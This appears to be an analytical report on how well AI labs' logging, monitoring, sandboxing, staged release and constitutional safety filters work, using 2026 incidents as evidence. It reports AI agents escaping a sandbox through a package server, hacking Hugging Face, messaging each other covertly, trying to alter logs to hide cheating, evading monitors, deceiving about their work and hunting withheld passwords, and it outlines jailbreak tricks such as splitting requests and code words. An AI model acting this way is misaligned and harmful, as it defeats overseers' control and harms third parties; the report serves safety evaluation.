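The people and programs whose actions a log records must not be able to change it. Otherwise, an intruder with administrator rights could delete the evidence, so a company should send copies of the entries to a separate system where those rights don't apply. During the July tests, some of OpenAI's models tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw. That is encouraging, although OpenAI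 could not have observed an attempt that removed every trace of itself. On 19 July, agents also read 956 stored passwords and keys, some of which belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

A log helps to stop a theft only if it records the activity, a person or program notices in time, and someone acts. If the chances of these are 90%, 50% and 50%, the log stops about 22% of thefts (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). It stops none if no one and no program checks it.

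An unread log may still help after the harm is done, because investigators can use it to reconstruct what happened. This doesn't recover stolen weights, but it can show the company which passwords to change and which other systems to check, and it may help prevent the next theft. A developer estimating a log's value should consider early detection separately from reconstruction, because detection requires someone to watch the log constantly, while reconstruction requires only that the entries survive.

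### Controls that slow an attacker down

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards included more than 100 new security controls, one of which was two-person approval. The company also allowed only approved programs to run on its devices, required extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and collected security records centrally, with automatic alerts for suspicious activity. It set up *honeypots*, decoys that no legitimate user has a reason to open, so any access to one is a sign of misuse.

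Anthropic explained what each control was for but gave no figures on how many attacks they had stopped. It acknowledged that allowing only approved programs is a defense against less sophisticated malware, and that the controls as a whole were not meant to stop hackers working for a state. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some staff or systems were presumably still exempt from some rules. An outside audit of the initial design led to important suggestions, which is a reason to have such audits and a sign that a company's own list of controls may have gaps.

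The limit on outgoing data is the easiest of these controls to analyse with numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and that no more than 10 megabits a second can leave the secure environment. Copying the weights out takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds

or about nine days. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, it would take about 13 minutes.

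The delay makes even mediocre detection useful. Suppose the security team has a 20% chance of noticing the theft each day it continues, independently of the other days. The table shows the chance that the team notices before the copy is complete. All the figures are invented.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 0.2% |
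| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 2% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 19% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 87% |

The alarm is equally good in every row. The limit alone prevents no thefts and the alarm alone prevents almost none, but together they prevent most.

The 87% figure assumes that each day brings a new chance of noticing the theft. If the alarm doesn't cover the route the thief is using, a theft that takes nine days is no more likely to be noticed than one that takes 13 minutes. A limit also has to apply to every route out. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only over time.

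A developer can choose between a tight limit on outgoing data and a fast response to theft. If its staff can detect and stop a theft within an hour, a limit of about 2 gigabits a second is enough to keep the full terabyte from getting out. If they need 11 days, the limit has to be about 8 megabits a second. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had unauthorised internet access for about 11 days before the company received the alert that led it to stop them.

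### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to contain them. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software from an internal package server that was connected to the internet.

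OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents still reached the internet by combining several previously unknown flaws in the package server. Agents that were supposed to work alone also used the server to leave messages for each other. They found passwords that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

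The isolation failed at the package server, which OpenAI had deliberately left open. Isolating each sandbox more strongly would have done little to prevent this.

OpenAI had several warnings. The table summarises those in its technical report, along with Hugging Face's public disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw unauthorised internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the alert on 5 July |
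| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
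| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The monitoring tool caught the agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The staff who investigated on 27 June found that the agents were using the package server as a message board, but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the failure to act in its title. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

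The repairs of early July, which blocked the known routes to the internet, didn't last long either. Testing resumed on 7 July, and according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about a day later at most. Other controls had some effect. On 9 July, for instance, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through the package server. Against an attacker that keeps trying, a control like this is useful mainly if it gives someone time to respond, and in this case nobody used that time.

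OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. The 19 July alert was about agents attacking OpenAI systems that had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation, so the two companies would probably have made the connection eventually. But Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack at least three days before OpenAI received the alert.

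### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had programs that read its agents' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have caught the relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

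This is the most favourable evidence for monitoring in the episode, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the improved version's success is not surprising. The estimate also stops when someone gets the alert, as the on-call staff did on 27 June, and doesn't cover what they do next.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes the broader claim that the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the attack. That may be true, but some of those safeguards block or discourage hacking, so the company could not leave them on and still measure how well a model hacks. A monitor that only watches would not have changed the test results, so its absence is harder to excuse.

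### What the records were good for afterwards

The logs were much more useful for reconstructing what had happened. When OpenAI took the package server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage. It also had the agents' chains of thought, actions and messages, and the files they had left in an outside account. Within hours of the discovery on 20 July, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas the models had used for messages. Without records, the staff might not have known that these accounts and storage areas existed.

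The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account, and METR and Redwood Research separately investigated how the agents behaved. METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that had joined the attack. Nobody could have worked out these numbers from the damage at Hugging Face alone.

OpenAI also used the records to look for causes. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and sometimes earned rewards for it. These findings suggest changes that extra isolation would not have revealed, such as removing impossible tasks or rewarding a model for stopping when it can't complete one.

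Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Every warning in the table falls outside those dates. Independent researchers therefore checked what the agents did during the attack, but the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand comes mainly from OpenAI. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing its own response.

Reconstruction also helps only as far as the company pursues it. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI's investigators found and fixed flaws in the package server. But they didn't work out why hundreds of agents had been using it to talk to each other, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

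### Breaches at Anthropic and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April. Mint describes the breaches at both companies as inadvertent. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. An independent testing company working with Meta had set up the test wrongly, which gave the model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

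How well Anthropic's logging worked depends on what led to the discovery. If OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old logs, the logs helped it reconstruct what happened but had failed to alert it for up to three months. If an alarm went off in April, detection worked and Anthropic was slow to tell the public. The two cases call for different remedies, so a developer deciding whether to add more logging would want to know which is correct.

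To guard against such misconfigurations, a program inside the sandbox could also try to reach the internet before each test and cancel the test if it connects. This might have caught a sandbox that somebody had left open, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because they created their own way out. The check would take seconds and provide evidence of how often sandboxes are open by mistake.

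### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra models, it monitors all tool use. Small detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and actions as a whole. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity.

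For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI was also building tools to stop all tests of a given type at once, and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

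Changing the default response to warnings could be worth more than improving the log. In the earlier illustration, the log stopped about 22% of thefts because staff acted on only half of the warnings they noticed. If a firm rule raised that to 90%, the log would stop about 40%. With an expected loss of $20 million a year, the rule would avert a further $3.6 million with no extra logging. However, staff would have to interrupt their work for false alarms, and the disruption could be considerable.

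OpenAI also hardened its research systems. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, added a second layer of network controls independent of the sandbox, and planned decoys to catch intruders. According to Mint, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters that the changes were "by no means sufficient" because models were improving so fast.

She was right within about a month. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to access the internet, where it reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI halted its most advanced training for the rest of the month. This escape was less damaging than the one in July, but it happened after OpenAI had announced its stricter rules, and a misconfiguration was again part of the cause.

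InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) gives one reason such mistakes keep happening. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI said on X in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train, and that these environments need access to many different tools. Any change could reopen a gap that the security team had closed, so a sandbox that passes a test one month may fail it the next.

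OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of all its most advanced models by 23 October, when it described its new approach. It now trains them to browse using a stored copy of the web. InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks earlier. OpenAI intends to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

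OpenAI also gave teams of AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for ways out of the sandbox. It had kept a few connections for collecting performance figures, storing logs and checking identities, and the agents found flaws that allowed limited internet access in almost every one of these services. The company has since fixed flaws and tightened the network. Logs are safest from tampering when they are stored outside the sandbox, but the model can also get out through the connection that carries them. A developer deciding whether to keep such logs should therefore account for the work of securing that connection.

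In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the agents in its search had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. A determined search by strong models is better evidence than the validation that preceded the July attack. But a future model may find routes that these models missed, and OpenAI's statement does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit. OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep searching and now uses the results in its safety cases.

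OpenAI replayed past cases in which a model used inside the company had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The new monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. This is close to the before-and-after comparison a developer needs, but there were few cases and OpenAI graded its own results.

The other test used decoys modelled on the July attack. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is some evidence of how the two models behave, but it doesn't show how well the sandbox would contain a model that did try. If Astra or its successors could recognise a decoy, the test might not be good evidence of behaviour either.

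### Cases are not trials

These incidents became public because something went badly wrong. A break-in that two-person approval prevented would probably never appear in a report, and the company might not even know that anyone had considered breaking in. Published cases therefore tend to make security measures look worse than they are. The companies' own estimates may be too favorable, because a developer that has just paid for a new monitor has reason to report that it would have worked.

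The next few years won't settle the matter on their own either, because OpenAI changed its monitoring, network, training methods and rules for responding to alerts within a few months. If it has no serious incident in 2027, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible or whether the company was lucky.

Alerts went off on 27 June and 5 July, before the break-in, so the July attack gives little reason to think monitoring is useless. It also gives little reason to count a log as protection without asking who has the authority to stop a test. For OpenAI that summer, a clear rule about stopping would probably have helped more than a more detailed log.

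To measure the benefit properly, developers would have to stage thefts and escapes themselves. A red team could do this at times unknown to the staff on duty, and record how many attempts the staff stopped in time. If the staff stopped 20 out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Stopping 100 out of 100 would lower that upper bound to about 3%.

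A developer introducing a new control gradually could also choose at random which teams get it first. Suppose it stages 50 thefts against teams that have the new log and 50 against teams that don't, and staff stop 35 of the first group and 20 of the second. The log has raised the share of thefts stopped from 40% to 70%, though with so few attempts, the true improvement might be anywhere from about 11 to 49 percentage points. If stopping a theft averts the whole loss, and the expected loss without any protection is $20 million a year, the log is worth between about $2.3 million and $9.7 million a year. Even the low end exceeds the $2 million cost, so the developer could justify keeping the log without waiting for a real theft.

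Staged thefts have the same limits as any other red-team exercise, so developers would also need to measure how much of their computing the monitors cover, how many attempts the controls block, how many alerts are false, and how long staff take to notice and then stop a problem. They would also need to count the incidents that outsiders found first, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI has published most of the relevant dates for one failure. Developers could publish similar figures for staged attempts and false alarms without revealing how their defences work, and people on both sides of the argument could then use the same numbers.

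## What staged deployment reveals before wide release

A developer can't simulate everything people will do with a new model. In a staged deployment, employees and then selected outsiders test it in real use, so the developer can fix or withdraw it before releasing it to the public.

A leak of the weights can end a staged release early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

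### How many uses it takes to see a failure

Suppose a model fails in a fraction r of its uses, for example by deleting a file that the user wanted to keep. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − r, and the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − r)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

| Uses during the stage | Failure in one use of 1,000 | Failure in one use of 10,000 | Failure in one use of a million |
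|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 3% |
| 3 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

If a failure occurs at a rate of r per use, a developer needs about 3/r uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So after 30,000 uses without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 10,000. The rate could still be one in 20,000, which would mean 500 failures a day if the public uses the model ten million times a day. That might be acceptable if each failure deletes a file, but not if each one gives someone working instructions for a weapon.

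### What breaks the calculation

The formula holds only if testers use the model as the public will. If their tasks trigger the failure only a tenth as often, 30,000 uses give a 26% chance of seeing it instead of 95%. The formula can also overstate the chance of seeing a failure when the same people use the model repeatedly. Suppose the failure depends on an unusual computer set-up that one user in 10,000 has. If 300 testers use the model 100 times each, the developer has 30,000 uses but only about a 3% chance of including such a user.

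Developers usually choose the testers themselves, and a tester who reports embarrassing results might fear losing early access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests having a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead. That would help with both problems, but the testers still wouldn't include the criminals who will use the model later.

Some failures go unnoticed. If testers notice one failure in ten, the chance of detection at 30,000 uses again falls to 26%, and if their tasks are also unrepresentative, it falls to 3%. Wide release doesn't necessarily make failures easier to notice. OODA Loop describes a spam operation that used an OpenAI model to write messages for about 80,000 websites and ran undetected for four months, until an outside security firm reported it.

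The rate of deliberate misuse isn't fixed, because attackers look for failures, repeat the ones they find, and can share their methods with thousands of others. A jailbreak that nobody finds among 30,000 ordinary requests may therefore become common a week after general release.

Finally, a two-week stage can't reveal a harm that takes three months to appear, however many people take part. For example, a user who is slowly coming to depend on a chatbot may just seem satisfied with it during those two weeks.

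### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI's staged release of the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It held back the larger versions because they wrote more coherent text, and it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media.

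*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how, in those nine months, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of disinformation and gave four research organisations early access. One partner, at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideology. Another, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The company had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but didn't consider it accurate enough to use alone.

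OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. Solaiman and colleagues admitted they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. They expected the staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skill.

It's hard to credit staging with preventing any harm here. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change its plans, but it went on to release every version. GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. Other groups had built similar models, and by November some had released larger ones. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the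 fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI did learn about the practical difficulties of staged release. It had to negotiate a separate legal agreement with each partner, and each additional partner made a leak more likely. It also had trouble finding out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2, which it needed to know to judge whether holding the model back was still useful.

Its monitoring may also have been aimed at the wrong things. When OpenAI later opened GPT-3 to outside developers, first in a private beta, it prepared mainly for disinformation and similar abuses. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, often in ways it had not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI had also limited output length to prevent long fake articles, but then found in a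 pilot study that the limit made little difference to violations.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview gives much better evidence about the first stage, use inside the company. The model had improved so much in training that Anthropic spent 24 hours testing its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer and users want) before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic had not done this with any earlier model. The testers ran about a dozen checks, including a replay of a week of real requests from employees. They found no sign of consistent hidden goals, and Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February 2026.

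Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) discloses a few dozen significant incidents. When asked to stop one evaluation, an early version of the model shut down similar jobs belonging to all users, despite warnings to be careful. Another time, it posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Early versions also searched computers for passwords that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from them.

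Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first allowed internal use. Its automated tests didn't reproduce long working sessions on networked computers well, and the incidents occurred in those sessions. Real use revealed faults that the 24-hour review had missed, and Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response. Nearly all the incidents involved versions before the final one. But the internal stage did not contain every failure, since the leaked material was already public and some outside pilot users had also received early versions.

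A small trial is unlikely to reveal the rarest incidents. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up its own wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic must have searched more than a million transcripts to find any at that rate. A trial of 30,000 transcripts would have had less than a 3% chance of including a case. Anthropic saw no clear cases in the final version of the model, but it would need about three million transcripts without a case to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million.

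Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April it gave access to a group of partners, around 50 organisations according to Dataconomy (2026), so they could repair important software first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, which OpenBSD's developers have since fixed.

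That repair is a real benefit, but we can't know how much harm it prevented. After a general release, criminals might have used Mythos to find the same flaw within days, or they might never have looked. A small group from a private online forum got around the restriction on the day Anthropic announced the model, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located, partly from information in an earlier leak, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

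The chance of a leak like this follows the same formula as the chance of a failure. If each of 50 partners has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Restricting access still greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but a developer should not plan as if it reduces that number to zero.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra by capability as well as by user. A small group of testers received its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The version for ordinary users went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

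Most of the published evidence comes from before these steps. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding tool. Monitors flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour from Astra as from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample of 54,000 tasks has a more than 99% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and about a 5% chance of including one that occurs once in a million.

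Those figures depend on the monitors recognising failures. Astra was less likely than Sol to mention incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Test results also conflicted. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authority, but the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes.

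Astra's release is weak evidence for the value of staging access among outsiders. OpenAI announced wider access before the first outside stage had produced any results, and a stage lasting days could reveal only common and fast-acting problems. The restriction on cyber capabilities may have prevented attacks, but nobody can observe what would have happened after an immediate release.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

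OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and to reuse the underlying model in later versions.

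The model was also better at persisting with difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model might have looked ready in a test that measured only how many tasks it completed.

This is the clearest of the four cases, because the developer found a specific problem and cancelled a planned release. An immediate release would have exposed users to behaviour that OpenAI already considered unacceptable, though how much harm this would have caused is unknown. The case is evidence for testing inside the company, since the model never reached the later stages. It provides little evidence about rare failures, because OpenAI could see the problem by comparing test results with those of the previous model, which suggests that the behaviour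 was fairly common.

The decision also served both safety and commercial interests. According to thezvi, Sam Altman described it as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an agent that misreports its work. The decision would be harder for a model that customers loved but that put other people at risk.

### Stages under competition

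Some people worry that competition will turn the stages into a formality. A company that fears losing customers can keep the stages but shorten them, or widen access regardless of the early results. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to The Decoder. The least careful company could then influence how long the others wait before widening access.

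Frequent releases make the problem worse. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of GPT-6 Astra, so a harm that took three months to appear in the older model would have appeared only after its replacement was in use. thezvi thinks the release cycle has become too fast and that OpenAI could skip a version without losing much. He also suggested that Anthropic, which then had the strongest model, use its lead to hold back its next one. Holding back a model would be much harder for a company that was behind.

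The release decisions of 2026 seem to have been more than a formality. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while its main competitor was ahead, and Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model, although its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to. OpenAI's plan to distribute GPT-5.5-Cyber more widely than Anthropic's Mythos doesn't prove carelessness, because the right amount of access depends on what each model can do.

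A company's record of approvals could provide a rough test of whether its review is serious. Suppose a serious review would stop one model in five. Three models in a row would still pass about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 51%), so three approvals prove little. Ten straight approvals would happen only about 11% of the time, which would be a reason for suspicion unless the models had been unusually safe. A single refusal shows that the review can stop a model, but not that it would do so when more money was at stake.

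### What developers would have to publish

To settle the disagreement, outsiders would need to know what each stage found and what the developer did about it. A developer could publish each stage's length, the number of participants and uses, and the share of uses it monitored. It could also list the problems by severity and say which ones led it to retrain the model, restrict access or delay the next stage. Anthropic's account of Mythos comes close to this, but "a few dozen" incidents could be a high or a low rate depending on how much its employees used the model.

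The developer should also report problems discovered only after general release. If the stages found 18 serious problems and the public then found 2 more, the stages caught 90% of those known. If they had caught only 10%, the developer would need longer stages or different testers. Stating beforehand which results would stop the release would help outsiders tell whether the developer had kept to its own rule.

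With these figures, anyone could estimate what staging had prevented. Suppose a failure happens once in 10,000 uses, and 30,000 early uses reveal it by affecting about three people. Suppose also that an immediate release would have led to a million uses a day, and that the developer would have taken ten days to notice and fix the fault, by which time it would have caused about 1,000 failures. If each failure did $500 of damage, staging prevented roughly $500,000 in damage, which the developer could compare with the cost of giving users the model later.

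The estimate would work best for ordinary faults, whose rate stays about the same as more people use the model. For misuse, the developer would have to guess how many attackers there would have been and what they would have tried. It could at least publish how often early users attempted misuse and how often they succeeded, and withhold the details of each method until it had fixed the weakness.

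## What the measures cost developers and users

A developer has to know what users lose by waiting to decide whether a staged release is worth the delay, and hardly anyone has measured that loss. The drawbacks of safety filters are better known because Anthropic has published two technical papers on filters it built to block help with weapons.

### How Anthropic's filters work

Anthropic begins with a list of rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution. Some rules describe forbidden content, such as advice on obtaining restricted chemicals, and others describe permitted content, such as school chemistry. A language model writes example requests and answers based on the rules, and Anthropic translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks. It then trains a smaller model to tell the forbidden examples from the permitted ones. When a new danger appears, Anthropic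 can change the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, paired two of these filters. One screens the user's request. As the main model writes its answer, the other estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore watch an answer appear as usual, without waiting for a final check.

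When the researchers left out the permitted examples, the filters caught far fewer attacks for the same number of false refusals.

### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues tested two quite different systems, whose results are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

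But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell that.

The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller, cheaper models as filters. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Its compute overhead was 23.7%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

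Forbidding more topics increased refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much as the version that covered only chemical weapons.

The thousands of hours of human attacks therefore tested an unusable system, and the low cost figures come from a different system that faced mainly automated attacks. People later attacked a usable system of the same general design and broke it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Four of the attacks got answers to every forbidden question, with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and took an average of 27 hours to find.

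### The 2026 version

Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others told the model to answer in code words so that the filter on its answers didn't flag them. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, its score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. A successful attacker might therefore get poor advice, though a better jailbreak could reduce the model's capability less.

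Cunningham and colleagues responded with a filter that checks each answer together with the request. It roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters. They then added a cheap first check so that the expensive filter would run less often.

In the final version, the first check is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes while it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate model would need about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to a second check, so the probe can be sensitive without bothering users. During training, the researchers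 averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word would not trigger it.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting what users saw. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

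Finding only one vulnerability does not show that the new system is stronger. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

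### Checking the baselines

The table gives the results that Cunningham and colleagues report for the four systems.

| System | Computing cost, as a share of the old filters' cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single filter for requests and answers | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter without a probe | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
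| Final version with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% and the 23.7% from 2025 can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of what the old filters cost and the second is a share of what the guarded model costs to run. If the old filters added 23.7%, the new system adds about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%), so the overhead has fallen by a factor of more than 20. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

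Even this comparison involves two different guarded models, so some of the improvement could come from guarding a more expensive model. A filter that costs $1 per thousand requests adds 20% to the cost of running a model at $5 per thousand, but only 4% at $25 per thousand.

The overhead also depends on how long users' inputs are relative to the model's outputs. In the sample Sharma and colleagues used for their estimate, the average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens, so most of the 23.7% overhead came from a second model reading very long inputs. The same filters would probably add less overhead for a developer whose users ask short questions and get long answers.

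Refusals fell by about a third, from the 0.073% listed in the table for the old filters to 0.05% for the final version. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it starts from 0.38%, but that figure counts conversations, while the 0.05% counts single requests. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final version, so the last step lowered computing costs and perhaps improved protection, but slightly increased refusals.

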